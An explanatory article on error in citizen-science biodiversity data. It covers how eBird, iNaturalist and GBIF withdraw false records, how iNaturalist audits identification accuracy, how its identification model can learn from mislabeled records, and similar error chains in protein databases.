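Rejected observations stay in the observer's records, according to both eBird and Massa, although Streby and colleagues complain that they are "permanently irretrievable". Reviewers can't change those records and only decide whether a sighting appears in public. If eBird later expands a species' expected range, reviewers can therefore go back and accept true reports they had rejected.

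Outside researchers have more reason to complain. eBird's optional download of unreviewed reports leaves out those that reviewers have marked Unconfirmed, so outsiders can't study what the reviewers rejected. eBird could release these reports as a separate file, with observers' names removed, to researchers who explain why they need it.

Streby and colleagues write that eBird keeps no backups from which to recover sightings that observers delete, and that no evidence of their own invented sightings remained after they removed them. They present this as a safeguard. But if they are right about the backups, nobody can now find out whether reviewers rejected the audit's 66 unaccepted sightings or never got to them.

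### A false spider leaves iNaturalist

Quarantine protects only people who haven't copied the record yet. Suppose Leo photographs a yellow garden spider in Minneapolis and asks an AI tool to sharpen the picture. The tool gives the spider the blue-green bands of a Joro spider, a species spreading through the southeastern United States. Leo uploads the picture in June, two people agree that it shows a Joro spider, and the record becomes Research Grade. In September, other users notice the false bands and vote the record down to casual grade.

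GBIF should drop this record quickly. In *Observations of cultivated plants on GBIF*, a GBIF employee explained that GBIF takes the full iNaturalist dataset every seven days and deletes records that are no longer in it, though iNaturalist tells users to allow a few weeks. A false eBird record could stay on GBIF for almost 12 months after eBird corrects it, because eBird updates its copy on GBIF only once a year.

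GBIF used to handle withdrawals much less well. In GBIF's *Issue 18103*, a data publisher complained that GBIF didn't automatically delete records that the source had deleted, so the publisher had to find them and email GBIF to request their removal. By January 2016, according to *Issue 18172*, GBIF was deleting records outright, and people could find them only in its quarterly snapshots. A user asked for a page saying that a record had been superseded and linking to its replacement.

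GBIF now keeps a "tombstone" page at a deleted record's address, according to *Determining if Occurrences Have Been Deleted*, a thread on its forum. The page shows the raw data from the source, so someone with the link can still see what the record contained, but nobody can find the page by searching.

Corrections can also stop arriving. If GBIF can't reach a publisher's system for a long time, typically six months or more, GBIF calls the dataset an orphan and may preserve the last available copy. Any false records in that copy will stay until somebody restores the dataset or corrects it by hand.

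Priya, an ecologist, downloaded 40,000 spider records from GBIF in July, including Leo's. When GBIF deletes Leo's record in September, her file doesn't change. If she downloads the data again, the record will be missing, but GBIF has no "deleted" flag to show her why.

A missing record isn't necessarily false. One participant in the deletion thread looked up 100,000 records that had disappeared from a regular download. Of these, 44,765 were still on GBIF but no longer matched the search, and GBIF had deleted the other 55,235. A good iNaturalist record can also leave GBIF because the observer has chosen a more restrictive licence. Platforms should therefore publish a list of withdrawn records with reasons. Leo's might look like this after he uploads his original photograph:

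| Record | Date | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10482 | 14 September | Withdrawn | AI tool altered the photograph |
| 10482 | 2 October | Restored | Original uploaded; now identified as a yellow garden spider |

The second row matters because without it Priya would exclude a perfectly good garden spider.

The list also depends on stable identifiers. In one case from the deletion thread, a record vanished from GBIF and came back with a new GBIF number, so a list of old numbers would have missed it. GBIF tries to reuse its numbers by matching the identifiers that publishers supply. If a publisher changes more than half of those in a dataset, GBIF notices and typically asks for a file linking the old ones to the new, but a smaller change would not trigger this check. eBird's records are easier to follow. According to Red de Observadores' *Manual de uso base de datos eBird Chile version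 abril 2019* (2020), a Chilean guide to the data, each record keeps the same identifier through reviews, updates and edits.

Priya's paper comes out in November with a map that shows a dot on Minneapolis, far from every other Joro spider. She correctly cites her GBIF download, but the citation may not preserve the data. For example, GBIF (2019) is the page for a 12-gigabyte download from 469 datasets. GBIF has since deleted the file but kept the details of the query, which visitors can rerun only on current data. A reader who reran Priya's query would get a map without the dot and might not know why.

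Priya should therefore deposit the exact table she used, with a version number and the source platform's identifiers. This is just as important with eBird data. Streby and colleagues, citing a Cornell Lab official, report that about 10 percent of eBird's existing contents change each year as people edit old checklists and reviewers catch up. At 2 billion observations, that would be about 200 million changes a year.

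Once Priya learns about the spider, she can remove the false record, release version 2 of the table, and ask the journal for a correction. A formal correction is worthwhile here because the dot suggests that an invasive species has reached Minnesota. If the record were one of thousands in Georgia, a note in version 2 would be enough.

But somebody has to tell Priya which records were withdrawn. eBird is well placed to send such notices because people must log in and describe their project before downloading its main dataset. Even if a platform withdrew one in 1,000 of the records in her file, one email listing the 40 identifiers would be enough.

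A software company has copied Leo's altered picture, labelled "Joro spider", to train an identification app. iNaturalist can keep faulty records out of its own model's training data. For example, it introduced a vote to set aside observations whose photographs show different subjects, which it estimated at about 350,000, partly because they distort the model's training. But it can't remove records from a company's own copy. The company can check the withdrawal list and remove the picture before it trains the next version, but only if it stored the record's identifier with the picture. Platforms could add a perceptual hash of each withdrawn image to the list, so that a company that kept only the picture and the label could still find it.

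## Auditing how much error remains

Lists of withdrawn records cover only the faults somebody has noticed. A repository can estimate how many others remain by re-checking a random sample of its records, or by submitting test records it knows to be false and counting how many get through.

Re-checking records measures how common errors are, so users can judge how far to trust the data. A low error rate doesn't prove that the reviewers are good, because the contributors may just be careful. Submitting fake records as a test measures how well reviewers catch them and how long a fake survives, but not how many fakes people really submit.

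A repository can use both results to work out how many false photographs contributors submit. Suppose a re-check finds false photographs in 20 records per 10,000, and 80 out of 100 planted fakes pass review. Contributors are then submitting about 25 false photographs per 10,000 records, and reviewers are catching five of them. This works only if the planted fakes are about as hard to spot as the ones contributors submit.

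### Planting test records safely

A re-check needs little more than willing volunteers. Planted records, like those Streby's team sent to eBird, deceive volunteers and can mislead scientists.

A repository that tests itself can ask for consent first. It could announce that fake test records will appear sometime in the next 12 months, without giving dates, and hide them from anyone who opts out. Reviewers would probably be a little more alert than usual, so the results might slightly overstate how well they normally do, but that is acceptable if it keeps their trust. At least two staff members should hold the list of test records, so that somebody can always stop the test. The test records shouldn't include rare birds, because people may drive for hours to see one.

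Clean-up is easier if the test records never leave the site. Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues report in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data* that iNaturalist sends GBIF only Research Grade records with one of three open licences. Staff could therefore mark the test records "all rights reserved", and GBIF would never receive them even if every reviewer accepted them. Staff would also have to keep them out of the platform's own downloads and model training. When the test ends, they should withdraw the records, tell everyone who identified one, and publish results only for reviewers as a group.

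### How iNaturalist checks its own records

In January 2024, iNaturalist drew 1,000 records at random and looked for validators to check them. To qualify, a person needed at least three "improving" identifications of the species or group, where they were the first to suggest a name that other users later supported. iNaturalist tried to find five validators for each record. It sent them links to their share of the sample and gave them two weeks to name each organism as precisely as they could.

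It then compared their answers with the name each record had when the sample was drawn. If that name was harlequin ladybird, the scoring would go like this:

| Validator's answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Harlequin ladybird | Correct |
| Two-spot ladybird | Incorrect |
| A ladybird, and the evidence doesn't justify naming the species | Incorrect |
| A ladybird, but the validator doesn't know which | Uncertain |
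| No answer, or validators who contradict each other | Uncertain |

Together, 887 participants reviewed 96 percent of the sample. iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!* reports that the sample included 534 Research Grade records, of which 95 percent were correct, 3 percent uncertain and 2 percent incorrect. Only eight of the 13 incorrect records were identified as the wrong organism. Three had a more precise name than the evidence justified, and two combined photographs of different organisms.

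Some validators had received observations of plants and animals from parts of the world they didn't know, so for the second experiment iNaturalist required validators to have experience on the continent where the observation was made. It then increased the sample to 10,000 (iNaturalist, 2024) and later narrowed the requirement to experience in the same country where possible (iNaturalist, *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway*, 2024). It ran a fifth experiment in December 2025.

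| Date | Records sampled | Where validators needed experience | Research Grade records correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1,000 | Anywhere | 95% |
| February 2024 | 1,000 | Same continent | 97% |
| March 2024 | 10,000 | Same continent | 95% |
| May 2024 | 10,000 | Same country, where possible | 95% |
| December 2025 | 10,000 | Same country | 91% |

In the February experiment, records still labelled "Needs ID" were correct 79 percent of the time.

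The fall to 91 percent in December 2025 came from an increase in uncertain records, not from worse names. Only 1 percent of the Research Grade records were incorrect, but 8 percent were uncertain, compared with 3 percent in the first two experiments. iNaturalist had contacted about 1,000 fewer validators. Among records with a clear verdict, 97.5 percent were correct in the first experiment and about 98.5 percent in the fifth.

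Callaghan and colleagues, some of whom work for iNaturalist, write that the 8 percent "had uncertainty in identification". iNaturalist says instead that it couldn't get these records reviewed in time and that many are almost certainly correct. But its scoring rules also count records as uncertain if validators reviewed them without settling the name. Of the 14 uncertain Research Grade records in the first experiment, only three had no validator. Validators couldn't confirm the name in seven cases and contradicted each other in four. An audit should report these groups separately, because more volunteers would help with the unreviewed records but might not help with the others.

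A sixth experiment followed in early 2026, again with 10,000 records. In the forum thread *Accuracy Experiment*, a user noticed that recent records had more incorrect and uncertain names than old ones. Another replied that people have had longer to correct the old ones, and suggested comparing records of the same age from different years. This is good advice for any repository, because otherwise its data will seem to be getting worse even if new records are as accurate as before.

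### An earlier result of 85 percent

iNaturalist's first attempt at such an audit produced a lower figure. Loarie (2017), in *obs jakob and wouter have ID'd*, announced a plan to recruit specialists who would identify records through a "blind" version of the site's tool. iNaturalist's co-founder Ken-ichi Ueda analysed the results in *Identification Quality On iNaturalist* (2019). He estimated that about 85 percent of Research Grade records had accurate names, with 91 percent for birds and only 65 percent for insects.

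The ten-point difference between the 2017 and 2024 results may partly reflect how the audits were done, so it is not a reliable measure of how much iNaturalist improved. The blind tool hid the observers' comments as well as the earlier names. One specialist who took part said this made their identifications less accurate, because some photographs showed several plants and only the comment explained which one the observer meant. The choice of specialists also mattered. When Ueda repeated the analysis with three botanists from southern California, accuracy was 8 or 9 points higher. One possible reason he gave is that the botanist who supplied most of the identifications names every plant in his region instead of looking for mistakes.

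Still, the earlier figure is a warning about the later ones, because the 2024 validators could see the existing names.

### Western Australian plants

A separate study used recognised experts. Thomas Mesaglio, its lead author, describes it in *The value of expert identification blitzes*. Over three weeks, 52 taxonomists, botanists, herbarium curators and skilled amateurs added identifications to almost 11,000 iNaturalist records of Western Australian plants. More than 7,000 of these records already had a species name, and 92 percent of those names were correct. Among those that were Research Grade, 97 percent were correct.

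Botany One's *The Wisdom of Green-Thumbed Crowds Brings Expertise to Western Australia* reports that 83 percent of the errors were in the right genus. Those errors matter little for counting genera in a national park, but a great deal for mapping one endangered species.

Accuracy varied widely between groups. The experts found one misidentified plant among 510 sundew records, or 0.2 percent. In the genus *Geleznowia*, 28.9 percent of the names were wrong, largely because botanists had recently divided one species into seven. A name that was correct when a volunteer gave it in 2019 could count as an error by the time of the audit. Auditors should count outdated names separately, since a repository can often correct those in bulk.

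The study has a weakness similar to iNaturalist's. Mesaglio's team assumed that an expert was right unless a second expert disagreed, and the experts worked on iNaturalist itself, where they could normally see earlier identifications. But these experts were less likely to defer to a stranger's suggestion, and some corrected their own identifications of museum specimens.

The more serious problem is that the checkers skipped many records of difficult genera, such as *Acacia*, because the photographs lacked the necessary details or no specialist was available. Mesaglio's team doubts that the 92 percent figure holds for those genera. An audit will overestimate accuracy if its checkers can leave out the hard cases.

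### What the experiments miss

When two or more validators checked the same record, they contradicted each other 1.6 percent of the time in the first experiment and 1.2 percent in the second. They could see one another's answers, so these low rates may partly reflect copying.

Several participants asked for a blind test. iNaturalist replied that this would matter if it were measuring the validators' skill, but it was measuring the records' accuracy. Blinding matters for accuracy too, because whenever a validator copies a wrong name, iNaturalist scores that record as correct. iNaturalist also argued that validators' mistakes could just as well make the records look less accurate. Honest mistakes can do that, but copying can only make the records look more accurate. If 5 percent of Research Grade names were wrong and validators noticed only a third of them, iNaturalist would report just under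 2 percent incorrect, close to the figure it did report.

Showing reviewers an earlier identification is a bad way to measure how often it was wrong. One commenter objected that nobody expects museum taxonomists to cover up the old labels when they re-examine specimens. That's fair if the aim is to find the best name, since an earlier opinion may contain useful information. *Extracting secondary data from citizen science images reveals host flower preferences* asked botanists to identify the flowers in 1,739 iNaturalist photographs of a wasp, and withheld the suggestions from Pl@ntNet's model to avoid bias.

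Another commenter proposed a good experiment in which two groups get the same records, but only one group sees the earlier names and the model's suggestions. The difference between their results would show how much the visible names influence people.

The method of choosing validators also reintroduced the model's influence. One participant in the third experiment was asked to check a beetle of the genus *Diplotaxis*. They had previously identified only three beetles in that genus, all by accepting the model's suggestions, which they couldn't really verify. Other users had evidently agreed with those identifications, so the participant qualified as a validator.

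A further weakness is that iNaturalist picks validators by the record's current name. If a few overconfident people keep identifying a common beetle as a rare one and confirm each other's identifications, they may be the only people who qualify to check those records. Choosing validators who know the whole family in that region would be better.

Averages also hide groups with lower accuracy. Most iNaturalist records show common species, and many of those are easy to recognise. In the third experiment, only 81 percent of Research Grade records of common European fungi were correct, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 68 to 91 percent. After the fifth, iNaturalist estimated 76 percent accuracy for rare North American insects, from a pooled sample of 74. The overall figure of 95 percent is therefore of little use to a researcher who studies rare insects.

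Most importantly, the validators were asked to name the organism, not to judge whether the photograph was real. They would have identified a generated picture of a monarch butterfly as a monarch, and iNaturalist would have scored the record as correct. The same would have happened with a picture altered to show the markings of the species it was falsely labeled as. These experiments measure the accuracy of identifications and provide almost no evidence about generated or altered media.

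### Finding no fakes in 3,000 images

A repository could ask about authenticity in the same kind of sample, but it would need a much larger one. Suppose experts who never miss a fake check 3,000 random iNaturalist images and find none. If the true share of generated images is *p*, the chance of this result is:

(1 − p)^3,000

This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.001. The experts can therefore be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.1 percent of images are generated. That would still allow 610,000 generated images among iNaturalist's 610 million.

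Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three:

highest plausible share ≈ 3 ÷ number checked

To lower the limit to one image in 100,000, the experts would have to check 300,000 images and find no fakes, which would take 5,000 hours at a minute each. If they recognise only 60 percent of fakes, the limit from checking 3,000 images rises from 0.1 to about 0.17 percent, or roughly a million images.

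The size of the repository hardly affects the percentage. A museum with 100,000 photographs would also get a limit of 0.1 percent from 3,000 clean images, but that would mean at most about 100 fakes.

Common errors are easier to measure. The 534 Research Grade records in iNaturalist's first experiment were enough to estimate accuracy at between 93 and 96 percent. Estimates based on only a few errors are imprecise, however large the sample. For example, iNaturalist estimated that 350,000 records had mixed subjects after finding two such records in its first sample. If it simply scaled up from those two, the 95 percent interval runs from about 40,000 to 1.3 million.

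### Correcting for checkers' mistakes

Real checkers miss some fakes and wrongly suspect some real photographs. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they survey a population with an imperfect medical test, and they correct for it with the Rogan-Gladen formula:

true share = (measured share − f) ÷ (d − f)

Here *d* is the share of fakes that the checkers recognise, and *f* is their false-positive rate.

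Suppose curators examine 3,000 images and mark 36 as generated, which is 1.2 percent. From earlier tests, the repository knows that they recognise 80 percent of fakes and wrongly mark 1 percent of real photographs. The corrected share is:

(0.012 − 0.010) ÷ (0.80 − 0.010) = 0.0025, or 0.25 percent

The uncorrected figure was almost five times too high, because about 30 of the 36 marked images were real photographs.

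This estimate is very uncertain. It would be zero if the false-positive rate were 1.2 percent instead of 1 percent. Even if the repository knew both rates exactly, sampling error would mean the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 0.75 percent.

For rare faults, the repository should therefore investigate all 36 images by asking for the original files. Suppose this shows that six were generated and 30 were real. With the false positives removed, the repository only has to correct for the fakes its curators missed. Six in 3,000 is 0.2 percent, and dividing by 0.80 gives 0.25 percent again, but this estimate no longer depends on knowing the false-positive rate to a fraction of a percentage point.

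### Checking risky records more often

With a purely random sample, checkers spend most of their time on common species. The sample can also include few records from some regions. The first iNaturalist experiment had only 20 Research Grade records from Africa. iNaturalist calculated that it would need a global sample of 50,000 to get 1,000 African records, but it could instead draw 1,000 directly from that continent.

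A commenter on the third experiment suggested a more general method. Each record's chance of selection would depend on how many records its parent group has, such as the genus for a species:

weight = 1 ÷ √(number of records in the parent group)

A record from a group of 100 would be 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one from a group of a million. The commenter thought this might cut the number of mallards in a sample of 10,000 from 25 to five.

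A small repository can use a simpler audit. In this invented example, it divides 100,000 records into three groups and checks the risky groups more heavily. A record of a rare species from a new account goes only in the rare-species group.

| Group | Records | Checked | Faulty | Share faulty | Estimated faulty records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare species | 1,000 | 300 | 18 | 6% | 60 |
| New accounts | 4,000 | 300 | 12 | 4% | 160 |
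| Everything else | 95,000 | 600 | 6 | 1% | 950 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,200 | 36 | | 1,170 |

The checkers found faults in 36 of 1,200 records, or 3 percent, but the repository shouldn't publish that as its error rate, because the checkers deliberately looked where faults were likely. It has to scale up the results from each group separately, which gives an estimated 1,170 faulty records, or about 1.2 percent.

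Heavier sampling of rare-species records also leaves fewer checks for ordinary records, where most of the estimated faults are. The estimate of 950 faults among ordinary records is based on just six found, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 350 to 2,100. The repository should check more ordinary records if the main aim is to estimate the total, but its current division of work is sensible if the main aim is to protect decisions about rare species.

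### A plan for a small repository

The same repository could run its audit as follows, with five volunteers:

1. **Choose the questions.** For each record, ask whether the name is right and whether the photograph faithfully shows what the observer saw. Decide in advance how to score outdated names and names that are too precise.
2. **Draw the sample on one day.** Save a copy of each photograph, its name and its provenance fields. In iNaturalist's first experiment, an observer deleted a record after validators commented on it.
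3. **Add 100 known fakes to the checkers' list.** Include altered photographs as well as generated ones. Tell the checkers that the list contains tests. Because these fakes never enter the live database, they need no clean-up there.
4. **Give every record to two people who work separately.** Hide earlier names, the model's suggestions and the other checker's answers. Leave the place, date and observer's notes visible, after removing any names from the notes. Choose people who know the region and the wider group.
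5. **Follow up doubts.** Ask the observer for the original file whenever either checker suspects the photograph. Send disagreements about names to a specialist.
6. **Calculate the results.** Scale up each group, and use the known fakes to estimate how many false photographs the checkers missed. Give a low figure that counts every unresolved record as sound and a high one that counts them all as faulty.
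7. **Correct the faulty records and publish the method.** Repeat the audit a year later with a new sample and the same rules, and compare records of the same age.

At two minutes per look, the 1,300 photographs would take about 87 hours, or about 17 hours per volunteer, plus time for follow-up. A repository that can spare only 20 hours could have two people check the 300 rare-species records and leave the rest for another year. This would correct errors in the records where a single mistake is most likely to mislead somebody, but it wouldn't measure the repository's overall error rate.

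## When a model's labels return as its training data

A wrong name that an audit misses can produce more wrong names, because iNaturalist trains its identification model on records that its users have named. This can create a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs enter the records that train its next version:

1. The model suggests a wrong name for a photograph.
2. The observer accepts the name, and perhaps a second user agrees.
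3. When iNaturalist retrains the model, the photograph becomes one of the examples for that name.
4. The new model is more likely to suggest the same name for similar photographs.

The original mistake can also come from a person. In *ID Feedback Loop*, the iNaturalist user Upupa epops (2018) blamed such mistakes on people who copy a name from a similar picture on Google Images without checking for look-alikes. A model can then suggest that name to everyone who uploads a similar photograph.

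### How a wrong record becomes an example

iNaturalist retrains its model every month or two. Besides the minimum of 100 photographs and 60 observations per species, iNaturalist's *Which taxa are included in the computer vision suggestions?* sets a limit of five training photographs per observation. The observations don't have to be Research Grade, although iNaturalist gives priority to those whose name matches the community's. A name that one person picked from the model's own menu can therefore become a training example.

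Species that have only just qualified are the most vulnerable. Six wrong records are 10 percent of 60, but 0.01 percent of 60,000. If each of the six has five photographs, they could supply 30 of the 100 that the species needs to qualify. iNaturalist's *Some thoughts on ML accuracy* explains that the platform trains on at most 1,000 photographs of a common species, and picks a different selection each time. If the species with 60,000 records has one photograph per record, the chance that a selection includes any of the six wrong ones is about one in ten.

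However, having many photographs helps only if few are mislabeled. If half of a species' photographs have the wrong name, about 500 of the 1,000 selected will too.

### The common earthworm

This seems to have happened with *Lumbricus terrestris*, a large earthworm with a dark head and a pale, flat tail. Most earthworms are difficult or impossible to identify from photographs of live animals, because species may differ in the position of a particular segment or in their internal anatomy. But iNaturalist called this species "Common Earthworm", which probably encouraged people to choose it.

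In the 2025 forum thread *iNaturalist's earthworm problem and how to fix it*, a volunteer who identifies earthworms wrote that the model suggested *L. terrestris* for nearly every earthworm, even those that looked quite different. The volunteer had just checked the roughly 4,000 Research Grade records of the species and found that only a little over half were correct.

A British specialist had found similar problems three years earlier in a set of iNaturalist earthworm records from the UK. Brown (2022) could accept only one record, or 1 percent, and confirmed that 16 percent were wrong. The photographs for the other 83 percent didn't show which species the worm was. The acceptance rate was low partly because observers hadn't stated how they identified the worms, but a form that asked for this wouldn't have made the photographs more useful.

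After a model update, the forum volunteer counted the results for 1,624 worms that people had named with the model's help:

| Name that the user chose | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A species | 47 | 710 |
| A genus, family or other broader group | 480 | 369 |

The remaining 18 weren't earthworms. Ninety-four percent of the species names were wrong, and 440 of the 710 wrong names were *L. terrestris*. In the volunteer's earlier count, nearly 90 percent had been wrong, so the update hadn't obviously helped.

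This is one person's count, and it combines the model's mistakes with those of users who picked a species when they should have picked a family. The count also doesn't prove that the loop caused the errors. The model covers very few earthworms, so it would misidentify many of the others even if every training record were correct.

Correct records can teach a model to make wrong suggestions. *When the CV has confidently mis-learned a species*, a 2026 forum thread, describes the banded and sycamore tussock moths of North America, whose caterpillars are easy to tell apart but whose adults look the same in photographs. Only the banded species lives in the far north of the range, so people there can safely name the adults. The model learns from those records and then suggests "banded" further south, where both species live, an error that correcting labels will not fix.

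### Why the model's test scores can hide the problem

iNaturalist tests a new version of its model on Research Grade observations that the model didn't see in training, with 1,000 chosen at random from each major group, such as birds or plants. It counts an answer as correct if it matches the community's name. Loarie (2025) reported in *Journal archives for January 2025* that version 2.18 was 88.2 percent accurate by this measure.

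Using new photographs prevents the model from scoring well just by memorising its training examples. But if the community and the model both call a certain kind of worm *L. terrestris*, the test will count their shared mistake as a success. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test records have the wrong name:

| Test records | Number | Model matches the label | Model is actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label is right | 950 | 850 | 850 |
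| Label is wrong | 50 | 40 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 890 | 855 |

In this invented example, the model scores 89 percent, but its true accuracy is 85.5 percent. If experts then correct all 50 labels, its score will fall by 3.5 points even though the model has not changed. The test can also mislead iNaturalist when it compares two versions, because a version that has learned more of the community's mistakes gets credit for repeating them.

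The test also omits many of the hardest records, because they never reach Research Grade. In the forum thread *Once something is incorrectly in the CV model, there's no removing it*, one participant took the published score to mean that about 90 percent of the model's species suggestions were right. Another pointed out that the score doesn't cover suggestions on records without Research Grade and is meant for comparing versions of the model.

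A reply in *Identification Quality On iNaturalist* similarly warns that iNaturalist's two accuracy figures are not comparable, because iNaturalist judged Research Grade records against experts' answers but judges the model against Research Grade records. To find mistakes the model shares with those records, iNaturalist would have to test it on photographs that specialists had identified without seeing any earlier identification.

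### How far errors can build up

A simple formula shows why the same loop can be a nuisance in one group and a disaster in another. Let *e* be the share of a species' training records that have the wrong name. Each round of retraining adds some new error, *b*, and carries over a fraction *k* of the old error. Errors carry over when nobody corrects them, or when the model's suggestions produce new ones to replace those that people did correct. Then:

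next *e* = *b* + *k* × *e*

If *k* is below 1, the error stops growing when each round removes as much as it adds, which happens at:

*e* = *b* ÷ (1 − *k*)

If *b* is 2 percent, the error settles at 4 percent when *k* is 0.5 and at 20 percent when *k* is 0.9. These values are illustrative, as are the figures below for a species that starts with no errors.

| Rounds of retraining | Error if *k* = 0.5 | Error if *k* = 0.9 |
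|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| 20 | 4.0% | 17.6% |

At one round every month or two, 20 rounds would take 20 to 40 months. If *k* is 1 or more, the formula has no stable level, and the error keeps rising until nearly every record is wrong or people start treating the species differently.

The formula also shows why a single clean-up may not last. If volunteers correct every wrong record of the species in the right-hand column but *b* and *k* stay the same, the error will be back above 10 percent after seven rounds. If they could instead reduce *k* from 0.9 to 0.5, the error would fall from 20 percent to 4.5 percent in five rounds and stay low.

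The first outcome resembles a case in *Once something is incorrectly in the CV model, there's no removing it*. Cicadas leave behind empty shells that are very hard to identify. Years ago, some shells labeled *Hadoa texana* got into the training data, and the model has suggested that species for shells ever since. The participant who described this had occasionally cleared out batches of wrong records, but never often enough to keep them all out of the next model. They eventually spent less time on cicadas, and the wrong names kept accumulating.

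### What keeps wrong names coming back

One common cause is that the model can't suggest the right answer. *Snubbing iNat data* describes how people misidentified Chilean nailwort, a small plant, as sandcarpet. The model then suggested sandcarpet first and couldn't suggest nailwort, which had too few records to be included. Each wrong agreement added another example of sandcarpet and made it harder for nailwort to reach the number of records it needed.

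This can happen even when the model isn't confident. A participant in the cicada thread imagined ten species with identical shells. One has 100 observations and is included in the model, while the other nine have 50 each and are not. The included species would be correct for only about 18 percent of shells, but it would still be the most likely species the model could offer.

Moving a doubtful record back to its genus removes a bad example, but it doesn't teach the model to be cautious. According to another participant, if any species in a genus qualifies for the model, iNaturalist doesn't train on records identified only to that genus. The model therefore never learns from the hundreds of photographs that experts have declared unidentifiable.

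Corrections also take time to reach users. On 7 January 2026, iNaturalist released a model trained on data exported on 16 November, so a correction made on 17 November had to wait for a later version. The delay can be much longer on phones. In July 2026, iNaturalist (2026) updated the live-suggestion model in its new app, moving directly from model version 2.20 to 2.30. The earthworm volunteer noticed that one species had dropped out of the website's model in February, but people using the app were still making model-assisted identifications of it in October. By then, some people had also learned the wrong name and could type it without help.

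Some cases remain unexplained. The model often misidentifies plain brown moth pupae as *Dargida procinctus*. Participants in *Seeking some insight on CV update frequency and how it works* had been correcting these identifications for years, until only one pupa on the site was Research Grade under that name. New misidentifications still arrived several times a week. People suggested that the remaining photograph's plain background made it unusually easy to learn from, or that the random selection of training photographs had left out similar pupae of other species. Nobody had tested either idea.

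### When corrections work

Persistent correction seems to fix many of these problems. The person who corrected the sandcarpet records in nailwort's range saw fewer misidentifications afterwards. For a long time, the model identified nearly every peat moss as *Sphagnum squarrosum*. Volunteers then identified enough of the other species for several of them to enter the model, and the excess *S. squarrosum* suggestions stopped. This probably worked better than only removing wrong records would have, because the model now had other species to suggest.

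Taking a species out of the model can also help. One volunteer moved about 10,000 records of the millipede *Narceus americanus* back to a group of species that people can't reliably separate in photographs, and the species finally dropped out of the model. At ten seconds per record, the work would take about 28 hours.

These are volunteers' impressions, and most lack before-and-after counts. But iNaturalist's audits suggest that errors aren't growing across the site. Validators judged 2 percent of Research Grade records incorrect in January 2024 and 1 percent in December 2025, after many rounds of retraining. Although validators could see the existing names, a *k* close to 1 for most species would probably have produced a noticeable rise in errors. The loop looks like a serious problem for certain groups, especially those with few experts and many look-alikes.

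iNaturalist has been working on a change that could help those groups. According to a statement that a participant quoted in the tussock moth thread, the model will suggest a genus or family when it has low confidence in the species, and iNaturalist planned to finish this work by the end of 2026. This should help with the cicada shells, where the best available species has only a small chance of being right. It is less likely to help with the tussock moths, because the model is more than 99 percent certain of the wrong answer.

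Participants in the pupa thread also debated whether iNaturalist should stop training on records whose only identification came from the model. One objection was that experts often pick a name from the model's suggestions because it is faster than typing. Another was that a rare species may have only one or two experts on the site, so its records might never get a second opinion. iNaturalist could avoid most of the harm by excluding these records only when a species has enough others. Common species would lose nothing, since iNaturalist trains on no more than 1,000 photographs of each.

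That would still leave the newest species exposed. A specialist could check 60 of a species' records before it first enters the model, which would take half an hour at 30 seconds per record. But the January 2026 model had over 1,000 more taxa than the previous one, and doing this for all of them would have taken more than 500 hours. It would make sense to start with species that have known look-alikes.

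### Copied functions in protein databases

Protein databases had a similar problem long before iNaturalist had a model. Laboratories can test only a tiny fraction of known proteins, so software usually assigns a new protein the function recorded for one with a similar sequence. The new entry can then become the source for another copy. If each copying step has a 95 percent chance of being right, the fifth copy in a chain will be right about 77 percent of the time, though it may look just as certain as the first.

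In 2002, Walter Gilks and colleagues developed a mathematical model of how such errors spread through a database. Gilks and Audit later applied it to databases that sort proteins into levels, and warned of "chains of misannotation".

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, checked 7,255 entries that four databases had assigned to 37 enzyme families whose functions were well established by experiments. They counted an entry as correct only if it matched the known sequence patterns of its family and contained the parts needed for the reaction. In the three databases that relied mainly on software, the average share of wrong entries ranged from 5 to 63 percent, depending on the broader group of enzymes. In Swiss-Prot, which experts review, it was close to zero for most families.

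The share of wrong entries also rose, from almost none of those submitted to one large database in 1993 to about 40 percent of those submitted in 2005. Schnoes and colleagues found evidence that errors had spread from older wrong entries, though the rise alone doesn't show that copying was to blame. The 40 percent figure shouldn't be applied to proteins in general, because they studied groups in which closely related enzymes do different jobs, which makes copying especially risky.

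In about 85 percent of the errors, the label was too specific. The software had typically placed a protein in the right broad group and then named a particular reaction without enough evidence. The earthworm volunteer sees the same mistake when somebody names a species from a photograph that shows only that the animal is an earthworm. In both cases, the broader name would have been correct, and copying it would have spread fewer errors.

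Corrections were rare. Schnoes and colleagues rechecked a random 111 of the wrong entries and found that 107 still listed the same function, three had been corrected, and one no longer listed a function. If 96 percent of errors survived every round, *k* would be at least 0.96, and the error rate would eventually reach 50 percent even if each round added only 2 percent new error. Wrong names on iNaturalist are more likely to be fixed, because any user who notices one can immediately disagree with it.

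A later study suggests that the problem has continued. Rembeza and Engqvist tested 122 proteins from one class of enzymes in the laboratory and found that wrong annotations in the class had increased over time. In a database covering all classes of enzymes, they also found that nearly 18 percent of the sequences had no similarity to any experimentally tested member of their class and didn't share a structural layout with one.

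The links between databases may help curators find and fix errors, and *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022) reviews ways to use them. If each entry recorded which earlier entry its function was copied from, a curator who corrected one mistake could also find all the copies.

### Expectations that come from past records

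Streby and colleagues argue that eBird has a feedback loop even without an identification model. Birders look at eBird's maps to decide where to go and what to look for. The app then shows them a list of expected species, and its filter automatically accepts reports of those species. Reviewers use the accepted reports to decide what to expect in future. The researchers worry that using AI to assist reviewers could "fully automate a downward spiral of bias".

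Each step is plausible, but the audit tested only whether eBird's filter and reviewers accept invented reports. It didn't measure whether birders' expectations change what they report, or whether errors grow from one year to the next. Reviewers also use their own experience, photographs and other people's sightings, all of which can break the loop.

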